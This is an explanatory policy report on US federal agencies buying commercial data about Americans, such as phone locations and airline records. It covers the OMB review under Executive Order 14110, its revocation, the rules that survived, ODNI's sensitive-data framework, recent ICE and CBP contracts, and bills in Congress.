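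Consent is difficult to certify. According to emails obtained by the news site 404 Media and cited in the joint comment, the Secret Service argued that it needed no warrant for app location data because users had accepted the apps' terms of service. A vendor could sincerely attest to consent on the same basis. The Federation of American Scientists' question about explicit agreement would be better only if OMB defined "explicit" to exclude agreement through a clause that hardly anyone reads.

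### Which purchases the advocates would stop

Sixteen organizations signed the joint comment, including the Center for Democracy & Technology. They asked OMB to adopt these rules:

- Law enforcement and intelligence agencies could not obtain a type of CAI protected by the Constitution or a statute unless they first got the warrant, court order or subpoena they would otherwise need to collect it.
- Other agencies could not buy such data and share it with them to avoid a court order.
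- Agencies could search protected data that they already held only after getting the same legal authorization.
- OMB would recommend substantial budget cuts for agencies that broke the policy.

The groups modeled this on a bill called the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act. They also defined CAI more narrowly than the order did, excluding lawfully public material such as government records, widely distributed media, and websites that anyone can use, even for a fee. Under that definition, an officer could probably still pay to look someone up on a people-search site open to everyone, but could not buy the person's phone-location history in the same way.

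The proposal depends on what the law requires when an agency compels disclosure, so it would have changed with court decisions. For example, the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling in *Chatrie* strengthened the case for including even short periods of location data. The proposal also went beyond the RFI because the groups wanted to limit intelligence agencies, while OMB had excluded national security uses.

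The Project On Government Oversight asked OMB to prohibit any purchase of CAI for law enforcement purposes "without an appropriate court order". Read literally, this would require a court order to buy even an address that police could otherwise obtain without one, so the joint comment's rule seems better designed. The group also wanted a privacy and civil liberties review for other purchases, and a ban on buying or using CAI to target people or groups in ways that violate antidiscrimination law.

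The Center for Democracy & Technology said in its comment that agencies should generally avoid buying personally identifiable information from brokers, even when it might improve public services. If OMB would not require legal process, the group wanted law enforcement and intelligence agencies to at least publish what types of data they bought, from whom, and for how much, and how many Americans the data covered.

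### The case for buying

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group, told OMB that agencies use CAI for critical work such as preventing fraud, providing disaster relief and countering terrorism. It opposed broad new restrictions and preferred safeguards for high-risk AI systems that affect people's rights and benefits. But it also supported privacy-enhancing technologies and clear criteria for judging vendors' integrity, so it partly agreed with the groups that wanted vendor standards.

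The data industry made similar arguments in other proceedings. The Consumer Data Industry Association (2024) warned that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's proposed data broker rule would hinder law enforcement and make fraud harder to detect. In *Response to Request for Information on Payments Fraud*, a 2025 letter to bank regulators, Meiser described LexisNexis Risk Solutions' view that consumer data supports identity checks, fraud detection and investigations.

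A warrant makes little sense for some uses of purchased data, such as fraud prevention. Suppose a benefits agency receives thousands of applications a day and compares each name, birth date and address with a vendor's records to find the few applications that need a closer look. The agency has no suspect yet, and usually no crime has occurred. Checking every application by hand would cost more and delay payments to honest applicants.

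This is a good argument against telling agencies to avoid brokers altogether, but a much weaker one against the joint comment, whose main rule applied to law enforcement and intelligence agencies and only to protected types of data. Under that rule, a benefits agency could keep checking addresses. Investigators would lose more, because purchased location data can produce a lead before they have enough evidence for a warrant.

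### Is disclosure enough?

Someone who favors disclosure alone could argue that Congress and the courts should decide whether agencies may buy this data, and must first know about the purchases. They could add that it would be odd to deny police information that an advertiser or a foreign government can buy. Writing for the Taxpayers Protection Alliance in *TPA Submits Comments to Office of Management and Budget on Commercially Available*, McGarry (2024) thought that warrantless purchases seemed to comply with the letter of the Fourth Amendment but were greatly at odds with its spirit. His group accepted that some federal uses were legitimate but wanted safeguards as well as transparency.

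The main problem with relying on disclosure is that it may come late and change nothing. CBP published a PIA for its location data in August 2024, after nearly five years of purchases, according to the joint comment. The agency acknowledged that people would not know their data was available to it, and that it had not mitigated this risk. A person who read the assessment still could not have found out whether CBP held their data.

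The Policing Project (2024), a center at New York University School of Law, disputed the claim that police need no warrant for data they have lawfully bought. It argued that acquiring data lawfully does not by itself entitle police to search it, and that tracking someone is just as intrusive whether the data came from a broker or a phone company. The Supreme Court already makes a similar distinction for phones, which police can lawfully seize during an arrest but generally need a warrant to search. A defender of purchases could reply that a broker, unlike an arrested person, has agreed to the search, but it remains unsettled whether the seller's consent is enough.

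The joint comment's court-order rule would end most bulk purchases of protected data by police, which the groups would welcome, because a warrant must be specific. A judge might approve a week of one suspect's location history, but could hardly approve a continuous feed from every phone in the country. An agency that wanted to keep bulk data available for emergencies might prefer to buy it first and get an order before each search, as the groups proposed for data that agencies already held. That would protect people from casual searches, but it would leave the government with a store of sensitive data that it could misuse or lose.

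For location histories and similarly revealing data, the case for requiring a court order seems stronger, because publishing a list of purchases does little for the people whose data was bought. For routine identity checks, notifying people and letting them correct their records would do more good, because a warrant does not fix errors such as a wrong address.

It is less clear that OMB could have imposed the court-order rule. The joint comment cited OMB's powers over budgets, procurement and information policy. OMB could use them to put considerable pressure on agencies, but Congress decides how much money agencies receive, and a later administration could withdraw the policy.

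## What lapsed and what survived after the order was revoked

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office, 35 days after comments closed on OMB's questions about purchased data. He did so through *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which revoked dozens of President Biden's orders and memoranda. Its statement of purpose criticizes diversity programs and border policy, among other things, but nothing in it suggests a specific objection to the review of data purchases.

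### What the revocation changed in law

After the revocation, the Director of OMB no longer had to identify purchases, evaluate how agencies handled the data, or follow up on the comments.

OMB's main privacy powers come from statutes, which a president cannot repeal by revoking an executive order. The Paperwork Reduction Act makes OMB responsible for overseeing how agencies manage information. The Privacy Act requires it to issue guidelines, and Section 208 of the E-Government Act requires it to set the rules for privacy impact assessments (PIAs). OMB could therefore have finished the review on its own authority. It could still restart the review, and it already has the comments.

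The revocation also did not automatically cancel what agencies had done under the order. In a second order on January 23, 2025, President Trump told his advisers on science, national security, and AI and cryptocurrency to "immediately review" all policies, regulations and other actions taken under the Biden order (Federal Register, 2025). According to the National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* (2025), they had to identify any action that was or "may be inconsistent with" the new policy of sustaining and enhancing American dominance in AI, or that was an obstacle to it. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions.

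The January 23 order gave OMB 60 days to revise two memoranda on agencies' use and purchase of AI. It did not mention the requests for information (RFIs), which imposed no requirements and so left little to rescind. An unfinished study of data purchases would not clearly have failed the order's test for rescission either, although someone who thought privacy rules slow AI development might have disagreed.

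### No known inventory or guidance

OMB is not known to have published an inventory, an evaluation or any guidance on purchases under Section 9(a), before or after the revocation. The October 2024 RFI is the last known public step in that work.

This is weak evidence about what OMB did internally, because the order let OMB keep the results private, and staff could have collected lists from some agencies without releasing them. It is better evidence that the public did not get the government-wide accounting that privacy advocates expected in 2023. In November 2026, Sherman was still calling on federal law enforcement to disclose what data it buys and how it uses the data (*Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?*, 2026).

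### What remains in force

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | What it means for purchased data |
|---|---|---|
| Section 9(a)(i) and (ii), on commercially available information (CAI) | Lapsed | OMB has no presidential instruction to identify purchases or evaluate how agencies handle them |
| Section 9(a)(iii) and (iv), on PIAs | OMB issued the RFI; the duty to follow up lapsed | OMB may still revise its guidance |
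| M-24-10 and M-24-18, on AI | M-25-21 and M-25-22 replaced them in April 2025 | They apply when an agency uses or buys AI, not whenever it buys data |
| Section 208 and M-03-22, on PIAs | In force | Agencies must assess some purchases, but the query exception remains |
| M-25-05, on data inventories | No replacement known | Inventories may include purchased databases |

M-24-10 and M-24-18 came from other parts of the Biden order, but they affected purchased data whenever an agency fed it into an AI system. Both were also based on statutes, so they stayed in effect until OMB replaced them on April 3, 2025.

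M-25-21, the new memorandum on using AI, keeps much of the old structure. It applies its strictest rules to "high-impact" AI, roughly, systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment covering data quality and potential effects on privacy. People affected by the system's decisions should have access to human review and a chance to appeal. M-24-10 also required agencies to notify people when AI contributed to an adverse decision about them, but M-25-21 has no separate requirement to do so. People who never learn that a broker's file influenced a decision are unlikely to appeal on that ground.

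M-25-22 covers agencies' purchases of AI. Agencies must involve their privacy officials early and throughout the process, and contracts must bar vendors from using an agency's nonpublic data to train commercial AI models without the agency's explicit consent. The contract rule protects data that the government gives to a company, but the memorandum does much less for people whose data a company sells to the government, since it does not require a warrant, the public's consent or an inventory of sources. It does not apply when an agency buys a plain file of phone locations with no AI system attached.

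### Could the data inventories reveal purchases?

M-25-05 comes closest to the inventory that Section 9(a) might have produced. OMB issued it on January 15, 2025, five days before the revocation, to carry out a 2019 law on open government data. It survived because it did not depend on the Biden order. The Congressional Research Service's *OMB Releases OPEN Government Data Act Guidance* (2025) confirmed in February that it was still in effect.

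The memorandum requires each agency to keep, and generally publish, a comprehensive inventory of its data assets, meaning organized collections of data. OMB wrote that a database an agency obtains by contract "may be a data asset", even if a private party owns the contents. Each entry must include the asset's name, description and level of access, and the names and definitions of its variables.

If an agency bought a file of phone locations, loaded it into its own system and followed the memorandum, its inventory would list variables such as advertising ID, latitude, longitude and time. A reader could tell that the agency had data for tracking phones, even if nobody outside the agency could see the data. The required fields that the Congressional Research Service describes would not include the price, the vendor, the agency's legal reasoning or how often staff searched the file, details that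 commenters wanted in an inventory of CAI.

It is less clear whether an agency must list a subscription to a broker's portal. The inventory covers data that an agency creates, collects, or maintains, and data "under the control or direction of" the agency. An agency with a thousand log-ins could argue that the broker controls the database. OMB's use of "may" allows that reading.

Agencies can also redact entries under Freedom of Information Act exemptions, which protect some law enforcement techniques and confidential business information. The Congressional Research Service expected agencies to differ over these exemptions and over whether to include purchased data, and asked how OMB would check for consistency. M-25-05 gives outsiders a reason to ask where a purchased dataset is listed but is a poor substitute for a review devoted to purchases.

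### The intelligence agencies' own rules

Section 9(a) excluded commercially available information (CAI) used for national security, but the intelligence agencies ended up with more detailed rules on purchases than the agencies the section covered.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued a framework in May 2024. Director Avril Haines later replaced that framework with memorandum ICPM 504 (01), ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information*. The policy remained in place after she left office. ODNI made a technical amendment to it under the new administration on February 6, 2025, according to *Intelligence-community rules for sensitive commercial data*.

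The strictest rules apply to "Sensitive CAI". Data falls into this category if an agency gets it through a commercial transaction, including a free trial, and expects it to contain any of the following:

- a substantial volume of personally identifiable information (PII) about US persons, a legal term that includes citizens and permanent residents
- more than a minimal amount of data on matters such as their health, religion, finances or political opinions
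- more than a minimal amount of data on activities that reveal, for example, a pattern of life or attendance at a protest

Months of location data from Americans' phones would clearly qualify, but newspapers and public records do not, even if an agency pays for a subscription. The policy also exempts limited samples that an agency uses only to decide whether to buy a dataset, and some data for research and development.

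Before getting Sensitive CAI, an agency must identify the need for it, have its lawyers confirm the legal authority, and make a reasonable effort to trace the data to its original source. It must also consider whether the data would still meet the need with Americans' information filtered out or masked. The head of the agency, or a sufficiently senior delegate, then decides whether the value of the data likely outweighs the remaining risks. In an emergency, the agency can complete these steps after getting the data.

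The intelligence policy covers data viewed through a vendor's portal as well as purchased files, because ODNI defines "access" to include buying a license to view data that stays with the vendor. OMB's guidance on privacy impact assessments, by contrast, exempts ad hoc queries of such a source. Section 9(a) left mixed uses unclear, but the intelligence policy requires an office that buys data partly for its department's other work to follow the policy as far as practicable. At the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, however, the policy binds the intelligence offices, not every criminal investigator or immigration officer.

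The policy also has large gaps. No judge reviews a purchase, and the official who approves it works for the agency that wants the data. If the agency finds the existing safeguards inadequate, it must adopt at least one enhanced safeguard, but it chooses which. It could require senior approval before anyone searches the data for a known American, or only extra training.

The record-keeping requirements are the stronger part. For each dataset, an agency must document, as far as practicable, the source, volume, purpose, legal authority and safeguards. The agency sends these records to ODNI every year. ODNI must report to Congress every year and to the public every two years.

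In September 2026, ODNI published its first public report, which Sherman described as short. It gave statistics on how much sensitive data the intelligence agencies buy, but only some information on how they use it and what they spend. The policy does not require the public report to cover data outside the sensitive category, and the report also leaves out purchases by the rest of the government.

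Sherman argued that the report had widened the gap in transparency between the intelligence agencies and federal law enforcement, and that Congress should also require law enforcement agencies to disclose their purchases. If spy agencies can publish totals without exposing their sources, immigration and police agencies probably can too. But totals alone would not show whether a particular purchase was lawful or useful.

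### Purchases in 2025 and 2026

Agencies kept buying and, as Gilmore (2025) noted in a law journal article on the data market, kept asserting that they needed no warrant.

In September 2026, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) awarded Thomson Reuters Special Services a $125 million contract for a service that can monitor 1 million people. Wilkinson (2026), in *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters*, traced the idea to an earlier contract with the defense technology company CACI. The government committed about $106 million to that contract, which ran from September 2020 to March 2025, so the program began before the Biden order and continued throughout the OMB review.

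When ICE was looking for a replacement in 2025, it asked companies about their proprietary data, court and property records, social media posts, international travel data and geolocation information. Its stated aim was "identifying potentially criminal and fraudulent behavior before crime and fraud can materialize." A Department of Homeland Security spokesperson, asked what would prevent misuse, declined to comment on "law enforcement sensitive methods."

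Critics told Wilkinson that nobody can reliably predict who will commit a crime. This objection is serious because even an accurate system would flag mostly innocent people if offenders were rare. Suppose that 1,000 of the 1 million people are planning fraud, and that the system flags 90% of them and 1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 offenders and 9,990 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in 12 would be guilty. That share would be higher if ICE monitored only people it already had good reason to suspect, and lower if the system were less accurate. The system's actual accuracy is not public.

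The surviving rules should partly apply here. ICE would probably need a privacy impact assessment, since continuous monitoring of a million people goes well beyond ad hoc querying. If the service uses AI and its alerts are a principal basis for decisions about people, M-25-21 would also require an AI impact assessment. Neither rule would stop the contract merely because it relies on purchased data.

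The Airlines Reporting Corporation, an airline-owned data broker, sold the government access to more than five billion ticket records, according to Biometric Update's *Congress moves to tighten oversight of commercial data in intelligence operations*. Customs and Border Protection was one of the buyers. 404 Media reported in 2025 that the agency said it wanted the data to help police find the domestic flights of people of interest. Biometric Update noted that airline booking records can include payment details, travel companions and special requests that reveal a medical or religious need.

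**A shared portal for intelligence agencies.** The Intercept (2025) reported in May that ODNI was planning a single portal through which intelligence agencies could use commercial data, including phone locations from mobile advertising. According to contract documents, the aim was centralizing and "streamlining" the agencies' use of this data. The portal could save money by preventing two agencies from buying the same file, and it might be easier to audit. It would also make it easier for many more analysts to search data about Americans.

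The portal shows that agencies can change how they use data without buying more. Patel (2026) made a similar argument in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, warning that the Pentagon's access to commercial language models gives it a powerful surveillance tool that it could turn on Americans. The warning is not evidence that the Pentagon has done so. But a rule that applies only at the moment of purchase would not cover an agency that later connected such a model to data it already had.

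### Bills in Congress

In April 2024, the House voted 219 to 199 to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, the model for the advocacy groups' court-order rule. The Senate did not vote on the bill, so it expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. No later version is known to have become law.

In 2025 both chambers considered more modest rules for the intelligence agencies. Biometric Update described a House bill that would have one official oversee purchases of commercially available information (CAI), brief Congress every year from May 2027, and account for the purchases in budget documents. The bill also included a section against duplicate purchases by defense intelligence offices. The Senate version would have required annual reports on sensitive CAI, including the amounts, vendors and legal authorities, and a public report every two years. Neither version banned purchases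 or required a judge's approval.

Congress passed the final intelligence act in December 2025 as part of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). None of the act's section titles mentions CAI, so any surviving requirement would be in a section on another subject. The Senate's reporting rules closely resembled what ODNI already required of the intelligence agencies. Enacting them would still have prevented a future director from withdrawing them, as a director can with a policy memorandum. They would not have covered purchases by ordinary law enforcement.

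In May 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew a proposed rule that would have treated many data brokers as credit reporting companies and restricted what they could sell. The bureau's acting head, Russell Vought, was also the director of OMB.
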